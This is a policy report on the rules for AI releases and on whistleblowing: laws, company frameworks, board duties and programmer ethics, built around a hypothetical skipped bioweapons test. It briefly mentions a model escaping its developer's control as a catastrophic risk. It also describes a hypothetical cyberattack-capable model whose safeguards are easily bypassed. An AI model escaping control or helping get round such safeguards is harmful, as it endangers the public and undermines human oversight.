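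The Code still lets the company choose who is responsible, and the company pays any fine. The fines are much larger than California's. For breaches of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, so a launch worth $50 million would lose money on average once the chance of a full fine passed one in six. Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

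### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

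The accord had no deadlines until December. Each company has now promised to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor before the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

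These commitments do not give anyone the power to stop a release, and they set no penalty for failing to stop one. The auditors may turn out to matter more than the board committees. If an auditor's contract covers the weapons test, the auditor can ask for the results and will learn that there are none. This is a useful check only if the contract also lets the auditor tell someone other than the managers who cancelled the test.

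### Who signs off a release

The laws leave these choices to companies, so the companies' own frameworks are where to look for who is responsible and what powers they have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve that developers had published after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for a practice the framework never mentioned to 100% for an exemplary one, with firm commitments scoring higher than wording such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

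The median score was 18% overall and 20% for governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it and what the board sees.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Safety officer | The board's part | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the reports on capabilities and safeguards | 49% |
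| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | None | A committee can demand reports and reverse decisions | 35% |
| Microsoft | Senior executives with delegated authority | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with unclear duties | Little or nothing stated | 25% |
| xAI | Unclear | None | Little or nothing stated | 16% |
| Meta | A leadership team | None | Little or nothing stated | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Governance bodies it does not identify | None | Little or nothing stated | 12% |

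Only Anthropic described a safety officer's duties in detail, including approving relevant training and release decisions and ensuring that safety work had enough resources. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them. An officer who has approved a release is badly placed to object to it. The score also predates the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

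OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the safety group's participation, so the group cannot veto them, but the board's safety committee can reverse them. Few of the other frameworks give directors a comparable power, though at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Directors can use the power to reverse a decision only if they know what was decided, and in the case of the skipped test they had seen a slide that read "complete".

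A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its peers would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that the problem may be companies' failure to adopt existing practices. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but seven of the twelve AI companies scored zero on internal audit. The second-highest governance score, 38%, went to the Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write.

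### Directors and the Caremark cases

Directors also have duties under ordinary company law, even if a framework doesn't mention them. Delaware law governs the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not SpaceX's, because SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

The leading case, from 1996, concerned Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for letting the illegal payments happen. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention. He also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

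The Delaware Supreme Court settled the test for directors' liability in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, not merely that they were careless.

Shareholders have had more success since 2019, when the same court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, the company's most important risk. In 2021 a lower Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over aircraft safety. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, it held that corporate officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. All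 three rulings let claims proceed without finding any director or officer liable.

SB 53 makes such a claim easier to frame. Delaware judges seldom let shareholders sue directors over a business risk that turned out badly, but directors are not allowed to knowingly let the company break the law. A large developer that skips a test it promised to run may now be breaking the law.

A suit over the skipped test would probably still fail. The directors had received a report on safety, so they had some system of oversight, and the report gave them no sign of a breach. A 2025 change in Delaware law also makes it harder to investigate what the slide was based on, because shareholders who request records before suing now mostly get formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. Even if the shareholders won, the damages would go to the company. They would also have to show that the breach had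 caused the company a loss, and a $1 million fine would barely cover the legal fees.

The directors' legal position would change if the head of safety sent the board a memo stating that the test never ran. If they then did nothing, they would be ignoring a known breach, which can make them personally liable under *Stone v. Ritter*. This risk gives the head of safety some leverage, but it also gives the board a reason to prefer less explicit reports, such as slides.

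### What the professional codes ask of programmers

The Caremark duty does not cover the programmer who deleted the check, but the codes of the two main professional bodies in computing apply to programmers who are members.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics, revised in 2018, requires members to report signs of risks that might result in harm. If leaders do not act, the code says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but it also warns that misguided reports can do harm themselves. Members of the IEEE, the engineers' association, pledge to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

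An older code for software engineers, which the ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society adopted jointly in the late 1990s, fits the skipped test better. Under this code, engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. Read literally, that rule would have barred anyone who knew about the missing test from approving the release. The code also states that managers should not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project.

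A programmer who ignores these duties faces few consequences. The ACM can expel a member, but programmers don't need to belong to the ACM to work. A civil engineer who approves an unsafe bridge, by contrast, can lose the licence that the job requires. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the boards discontinued it in 2019. The ACM had opposed licensing software engineers, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. There is also little evidence that reading the ACM's code changes what programmers do. In one experiment, it had no clear effect on developers' decisions.

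### When reporting becomes a duty

The ACM's wording leaves open when an employee must go outside the company. The philosopher Richard De George proposed an answer in *Business Ethics* (1982), working from cases such as the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. In his view, employees may go public if the company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public, they have told their superior, and they have then tried every channel inside the company, up to the board if necessary. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer of the danger, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change and is worth the risk to themselves.

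The programmer in the story would have no duty to report on this account, and might not even have permission. Nobody knows whether the model will do serious harm, because the test for that never ran. The framework and the record of the deleted check prove a breach, but not that the model is dangerous. De George's conditions would be much easier to meet if the model had failed the test and gone on sale anyway, so a company could keep its staff free of any duty to report by not testing at all.

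One fix is to count exposing the public to a grave, unmeasured risk as a serious harm. The programmer would then be justified in going public once the internal channels had failed, though ten days might not be enough time to try them all before launch. Whether the programmer had a duty to go public would still depend on the chance of success, which a $1 million fine after the release would do little to improve.

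The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that conditions like De George's leave out many of the people we most admire for speaking up. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, had opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded and killed its crew. He testified about the launch decision afterward, when it was too late to prevent the deaths. Davis thought Boisjoly still had a duty to testify, because staying silent would have made him part of a wrong.

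On Davis's "complicity theory", employees must reveal what they know when

- they learned it through their work for an organisation they belong to voluntarily;
- they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- they believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal it; and
- both beliefs are justified and true.

The programmer now plausibly has a duty, because the company broke a promise about biological weapons and let the public think it had kept it, and the programmer helped by deleting the check. This holds even if no one is ever hurt. But the programmer must be justified in believing that the test never ran, and so has no duty yet if a manager has credibly explained that another team took over the test. The head of safety is also implicated, even though she objected, if the company relies on her team's other results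 to present the release as safe.

Under Davis's conditions, an engineer on another team who comes across the deleted check has no duty to report it, because that engineer contributed nothing to the wrong. Neither does the contractor whose job disappeared. This is an awkward gap in the theory, since their evidence might be just as good and they would have less to fear from an investigation. Davis puts the duty on the people who took part, who are the most likely to incriminate themselves by speaking.

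Complicity is still the better starting point for safety testing, because employees can know that their company has broken a promise long before anyone can know whether the model is dangerous. It should be supplemented with a duty for bystanders, who could at least be expected to report internally, where the personal risk is usually lower.

### On paper and in practice

Someone who read all these texts could work out that the company would be penalized for the skipped test, and could often identify the executives or committee that should have approved the release. But the texts cannot show whether those people actually make that decision. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more than it publishes, or less. Six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not done so. xAI published a framework that committed it to sharing evaluation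 results, but then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured conduct more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was just over 50%, but only 17% for the promise to protect trained models from theft. They could score only what the companies had disclosed, so a low score might mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing how.

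The same uncertainty applies to the industry's best-described safety job, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases. Anthropic earned 75% for having this officer, and the score would be the same whether the officer can stop a launch or only signs off on what the chief executive has already decided.

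## What protection the law and company policies give to people who report

An employee who objects to a launch and is overruled can still go to the board, a regulator or a reporter. Whether the company may then fire them depends on where they work, what their job is, what they report and whom they tell. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, describes American protection as a patchwork. Federal statutes protect people who report in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but private-sector employees have no general federal protection. The most important laws for staff at AI developers are those in California and Europe. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been before Congress since May 2025.

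### Four regimes compared

| | California Labor Code 1102.5 | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees in California | Employees who assess or manage safety risks | Employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
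| What they may report | A breach of any federal, state or local law or rule | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, risk staff with power to investigate | The company's own channel, national authorities, EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
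| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Burden of proof | Employee shows the report contributed to the punishment; employer must then justify it | Same | Employee shows a report and a harm; employer must then justify it | Same as California |
| Remedies | Lost pay, legal costs, a penalty paid to the employee | Legal costs, court orders against retaliation | Set by each country, but must include full compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
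| Telling the public | No protection | No protection | Protected if official channels fail or the danger is imminent | No protection |

None of the four laws pays a reward. In the earlier example, the programmer stood to lose $1.2 million on average by reporting, and these laws can only reduce that loss.

Employees who make a mistaken report are still protected if they reasonably believed it was true. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to best practice, explain that a belief is reasonable if someone with similar expertise would have reached it in the same circumstances. An employee who reports that a test was skipped therefore keeps their protection even if another team had run it, as long as the evidence at the time suggested that no one had.

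The burden of proof often decides the case, because employers seldom admit why they dismissed someone. Suppose the programmer reports the skipped test in March and the company dismisses them in May, citing missed deadlines. Under the contributing-factor test, the programmer only has to show that the report was one of the reasons. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway. California's SB 497 goes further by presuming that a punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

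### California's two layers of protection

Section 1102.5 is the broader of the two California laws. It covers employees even when reporting is part of their job, which matters for safety testers because employers might otherwise argue that the testers were only doing what they were paid to do. It also forbids employers from punishing someone they suspect of planning to report.

According to LawAI, the section's main weakness is that it protects only reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 has made that weakness less serious, because a large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks a state statute. Kodama and Chen therefore conclude that any employee in California is protected when reporting such a breach. The programmer in the skipped-test example could report the skipped test to the attorney general or to a manager with power to correct it, even though safety is not the programmer's job.

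SB 53's whistleblower clauses add protection for reporting a danger when nobody has broken a rule, but they cover far fewer people because they apply only to staff who assess or manage risk. A head of safety or a tester qualifies, but a programmer or a contractor probably doesn't. Transformer noted that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly.

The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must cause that harm in one of a few listed ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. The attacks might kill hundreds of people, but the risk would not qualify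 because conventional explosives are not on the list.

Large developers must also run an internal channel where risk staff can report anonymously, and must update the person who reported each month on the investigation. Risk staff may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief, which is harder to show, so an employee with a sincere but poorly founded worry could use the channel properly and still lose a retaliation case. Anonymity may not help much either. If only ten people knew that the weapons test never ran, the company can narrow its search to them, and the details that make the report convincing may identify its author.

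### Europe since August 2026

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Since August 2026, it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects volunteers and contractors' staff, many of whom American law leaves out. Employees also have less to prove, because once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to show that it acted for another reason.

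The Directive also requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give the whistleblower substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend that American legislators copy these deadlines. They argue that people mostly stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, and deadlines at least make an agency's inaction visible.

An employee can report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, nine months before the EU Whistleblower Directive began to protect people who report violations of the AI Act. Anyone who used the tool in those months could report securely but had less certain protection from retaliation by their employer.

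Most of the people who build these models work in California, and the Directive protects only those whose employment contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act would also have trouble relying on Californian law, because Section 1102.5 concerns breaches of American laws and the outside authorities listed in SB 53 are Californian and federal. The engineer would have to fall back on the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about large-scale risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The promise also covers people who aren't employees and risks that break no law. But companies make it to a regulator, so an engineer who lost their job probably couldn't sue over it.

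### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would let employees report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security without identifying a law that the company had broken. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider this its most important feature and argue that it matters for new technology because the law lags behind. When the music-sharing service Napster started in 1999, nobody could be sure whether it was legal, and the courts took years to decide. The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model.

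For decades, the law has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", so judges already know how to apply the phrase. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) add that courts have not taken the phrase to require a catastrophe, which makes this standard easier to meet than SB 53's. It may still exclude some of the dangers that worry AI researchers. A policy analyst told Transformer that a "public health" standard might not cover a model that was dangerously good at persuading people.

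Unlike the older law, the bill requires that the employee be reporting the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, and it doesn't define an appropriate response. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the phrase. They argue that it would make whistleblowers prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. An employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic, and courts would need years to settle what the phrase meant.

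The condition has a sensible purpose, since a company that finds a danger and fixes it hasn't done anything that needs reporting. The bill's standard of belief would also help the employee, who should only need reasonable grounds for thinking the response inadequate. But most disputes inside an AI company are about whether a safeguard is good enough, and under this phrase a judge would have to settle that technical question before deciding whether the employee had any protection. The older wording would avoid this problem with no obvious loss to the public.

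The bill has made little progress. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the House version went to a committee the day it was introduced and was still there six months later. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, but it had not had one when they wrote in August.

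Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft published in June, contains most of Grassley's remedies but defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law only. It covers reports of danger through a cross-reference to the statute that protects federal employees. This avoids the phrase about responding appropriately, but a court would have to decide how rules written for civil servants apply to a private company. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the whistleblower provisions to earlier bipartisan bills.

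The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted to "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and argued that whistleblower standards belong at the federal level. General laws such as section 1102.5 would have remained enforceable, but SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers might not have.

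The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that in July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a formal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They left out the whistleblower section, and none of the bill's nine sections is devoted to whistleblowers. The bill would override state rules on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, but it does not list whistleblower law, so California's protections would probably remain. It would also give large developers a federal duty to follow their frameworks. Because section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal law too, the programmer could still report the skipped test.

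In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan's tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still showed no action beyond the bill's referral to committees.

### People and losses the bills leave out

Outside evaluators may know as much about a dangerous model as the staff who built it. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent testing organisations who could notice that a developer had published only its favourable results, or had designed a test to make the model appear less capable than it was. The developer often gives these organisations access under an unpaid partnership. The House draft defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work, so it would not protect these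 researchers against the developer.

Unpaid academics and volunteers who test models for weaknesses are in the same position, and a developer can punish them by closing their accounts. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can justify closing an account, but not if the real reason is that the researcher found something inconvenient.

Narrow definitions have weakened whistleblower laws before. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud against shareholders. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' employees in 2014. To avoid similar gaps, Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone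 who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

Another gap is that back pay may not include equity. Self-reported figures put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. Courts disagree about whether back pay includes shares that an employee has not yet earned the right to keep, and one court recently held that stock options are not wages. If the programmer earns the median, half of it in equity, and wins their case two years after being dismissed, double back pay comes to about $2.2 million if the court counts the equity, but only about $1.1 million if it doesn't. The smaller award would not replace $2 million in lost shares. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay, which would take one sentence.

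Many employees also hold US visas that depend on their employer, but none of the bills mentions immigration status. A worker on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The House draft would give the Labor Department 180 days to decide a retaliation complaint before the worker could go to court. An employee with a strong case might have to leave the country long before anyone heard it. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting such workers stay for up to two years at a time while a complaint is pending, so that protection begins when they file and doesn't depend on winning.

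Under the federal bills, the company would pay damages to an employee dismissed for reporting, and the manager who dismissed them would usually pay nothing. An existing federal law allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives truthful information about a federal offence, but only if they gave it to a law enforcement officer. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for companies and up to a year in prison for individuals who deliberately retaliate, or up to five years if the employee had reported a serious danger. They cite criminal provisions in California and Oklahoma as precedents, and expect the penalties to work mainly by deterring retaliation, with few prosecutions.

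### Contracts that silence people even when unenforceable

AI companies usually require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and some have added non-disparagement clauses, as OpenAI did in the exit agreements that caused a scandal in 2024. The federal bills would make such contracts unenforceable against someone who makes a protected disclosure. They would also let that person go to court even if their contract required private arbitration.

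This helps employees who have already spoken, but it may not reassure those who are still deciding whether to speak. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. Even an employee who does know may not want to pay for a lawsuit to prove it. A company therefore has a reason to keep a clause it can't enforce.

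In American securities law, Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Imposing a contract that would discourage such a report violates the rule, even if the contract hasn't silenced anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

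The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it doesn't help someone who wants to report an untested model as a danger to the public. But lawyers for OpenAI employees used it in 2024 to argue that the company's agreements were unlawful. Gitau and colleagues want a version for AI that bans any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a protected report.

California's SB 53 already does part of this by forbidding developers to make or enforce a contract that "prevents" risk staff from reporting to the authorities. A vague clause that frightens staff out of reporting without forbidding it might not fall under that ban, though it would probably break a rule modelled on the SEC's. Such a rule would also need an agency to enforce it. The SEC can read a company's standard contract and penalise the company before anyone complains, while the federal AI bills rely on employees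 to bring cases after they have suffered retaliation.

### The employers' case for limits

AI companies have reasons to resist very broad protection. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's methods by calling the disclosure whistleblowing. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help terrorists or foreign governments reproduce it.

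These are good arguments against protecting people who publish technical details, but weak ones against protecting confidential reports to a regulator. Federal law has made a similar distinction since 2016. Someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, can't be sued or prosecuted for it. The proposed federal act would also cover only reports to confidential recipients, and Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

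Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public when official channels have failed, when they reasonably think those channels would be useless or lead to retaliation, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The condition about useless channels is the riskiest for employers, because an employee who distrusts a regulator could often claim to meet it. A narrower rule could protect employees who disclose that a company skipped a promised test, without protecting publication of the test itself. This would tell the public what it needed to know without revealing information that could help someone build a weapon.

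Employers also fear unfounded claims. A poor performer who expects to be dismissed could file a report first and, in California, benefit from the 90-day presumption. The company can rebut the presumption with records of the poor performance, but it must pay lawyers to do so. The requirement that employees reasonably believe what they report screens out the weakest claims. It works less well where experts disagree about what is dangerous, because many alarming beliefs could then count as reasonable. A specialist office that received reports in confidence, as LawAI recommends, would help both employers and employees if its staff understood the technology.

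The industry has not fought hard over these limits. Anthropic criticised the whistleblower protections in SB 1047 while supporting the bill, and later supported SB 53, which has narrower protections. Some trade associations opposed SB 53, but no individual AI company did so openly, according to Transformer. Bullock and Arnold note that a ban on retaliation doesn't delay a product or require any paperwork, which may explain why even opponents of AI regulation have accepted it.

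### Reporting inside the company

Company policies matter because most people raise a concern internally first. They can cover things the law doesn't, such as a danger that breaks no law and falls below SB 53's threshold. But the company writes the policy, investigates the report and decides what happens to the person who made it.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer found that the policy was general and offered few specific guarantees. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit or an investigation. The team's lawyers have a professional duty to the company and may see the programmer's account of the skipped test mainly as a legal risk. OpenAI can also dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, so a general promise of fair treatment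 may not reassure someone with millions of dollars in unsold equity.

Ganz and Koch recommend putting the board in charge of a reporting channel that is independent of both the executives and the legal team, and letting employees report to the board directly. SB 53 requires the channel to be anonymous and "reasonable", which leaves companies a lot of room to decide how it works. For the skipped test, a channel that ended with the chief executive or the research manager would be of little use. It would be better for the report to reach the directors, since they can demand the results.

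The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, began a campaign in July 2025 to make companies publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers that had. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about their plans. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter. SB 53 requires developers to notify risk staff of their rights, but outsiders can't judge from such a notice whether a company's reporting channel is any good.

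The campaign also asks companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to doing this. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company has few problems or its staff don't trust the reporting channel. The number of reports alone wouldn't be enough, since a rise can mean more misconduct or more trust. It would be more useful to know how many reports led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still worked at the company a year later.

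### A dangerous but lawful release

Bullock and Arnold imagine a case that tests all these rules. In a routine safety evaluation, a company finds that its newest model can, with a little manipulation, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with added safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around. In the original version, the company also misrepresents the test results, which SB 53 now probably forbids. Suppose instead that it describes the results accurately and follows its framework exactly. A member of the testing team confidentially sends the full results to California's attorney general, and the company fires her.

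Section 1102.5 doesn't protect her, because she has no reason to think the company broke a law. SB 53 covers her as a member of the risk staff, but damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below its $1 billion threshold. She would have to show that she reasonably expected the attacks to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, perhaps by shutting down hospitals. If the model had helped to make biological weapons, she would easily meet the threshold. A programmer on another team who sent the same evidence would still have no protection under either law.

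She would be better protected in New York or Illinois, whose general whistleblower laws cover substantial and specific dangers to the public even when no law has been broken. She would also have a good argument for protection if she had a European contract. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a release with weak safeguards might be illegal there.

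Grassley's bill would cover the danger, but the company would argue that it had responded by adding safeguards, and the case would depend on whether that response was appropriate. Under the House draft, she would have to persuade a court that the cross-reference to the civil service statute applied to her. Neither bill would protect her if she had gone to a newspaper.

Even a law that protected her job might not protect her from a lawsuit over the documents. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets applies only to people who report a suspected violation of law, and she was reporting a danger. Kodama and Chen advise employees to consult a lawyer before they report anything, and many lawyers who handle such cases offer a free consultation. The lawyer might tell her to describe the danger to the attorney general and leave the test results where they were.

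## Experiments and surveys: do programmers and other staff speak up?

The tester in that example sent her results to the attorney general. Most people say they would do something similar, but in a well-known experiment that gave people a real chance to report misconduct, fewer than one in ten did. Legal protection raises the detection probability only if staff use it, so researchers have put hypothetical dilemmas to programmers, staged wrongdoing in laboratories and surveyed people who work at AI companies. Hypothetical dilemmas are the easiest of these studies to run but the least reliable guide to behaviour.

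### Programmers and the code of ethics

The ACM intends its code of ethics, which tells programmers to report signs of danger, to guide their decisions at work. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018). They gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. The students earned extra course credit, and a survey company recruited the developers for $4,000.

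Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and the rest came from an older study of business students.

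Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. The result held when the researchers limited the code group to students who had opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the page.

One dilemma, close to the case of the skipped test, resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official inspection. Of the 105 professionals, 42 (40%) said they would write software to evade the test, as did 12 of the 63 students (19%). Among the professionals, the share was 43% for those who had seen the code of ethics and 38% for those who hadn't. If these answers are any guide, a manager who wanted a safety check deleted would on average need to ask only two or three programmers to find one who agreed.

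The result for the code itself is weaker than it looks. Both groups had read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, not with no mention of ethics at all. The sample was also small, with groups of 78 and 90 people. In the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 74% of the people who had seen the code chose the more popular action, against 62% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 230 people in each group.

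McNamara and colleagues repeated the business-student experiment with programmers, and the original had also found no significant effect. Several other studies outside computing found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics in front of them. Nobody seems to have published a later replication with software developers.

The students' answers did vary with what they knew about the scandal. None of the 19 who mentioned Volkswagen would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about infamous cases might work better than giving them a code of ethics. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Ethics in Decision Making* (2022), a commentary on the experiment, notes that this sample was very small. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such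 news may already have cared more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, too few to check whether the pattern held among professionals.

### Bad news about software projects

A programmer who decides not to cheat must still decide whether to tell anyone. Information systems researchers have studied a milder version of this choice, in which an employee knows that a software project is in trouble but the managers do not. In *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects* (2003), Jeff Smith and Mark Keil set out a theory of why employees keep quiet. It builds on a model in which people first judge whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether they are responsible for reporting it, and only then whether they are willing to. An employee can be sure that the directors should hear about a missing test and still think the head of safety should tell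 them.

Smith and Keil had already tested part of this with Gordon Depledge in a role-playing experiment, *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001). Participants were more inclined to think the problem should be reported when failure would do more damage, or when someone had behaved wrongly. This is only partly encouraging for AI safety, because a skipped test involves obvious wrongdoing but nobody knows how much damage it might do.

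ChongWoo Park and Keil studied how the workplace affects reporting in *Organizational Silence and Whistle-Blowing on IT Projects* (2009). Their participants also played a role in a written scenario, in which the researchers varied the company's structure and policies, its managers' habits, and how much employees differed from the people at the top. All of these could create a "climate of silence", a shared sense that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and participants who perceived such a climate were less willing to report.

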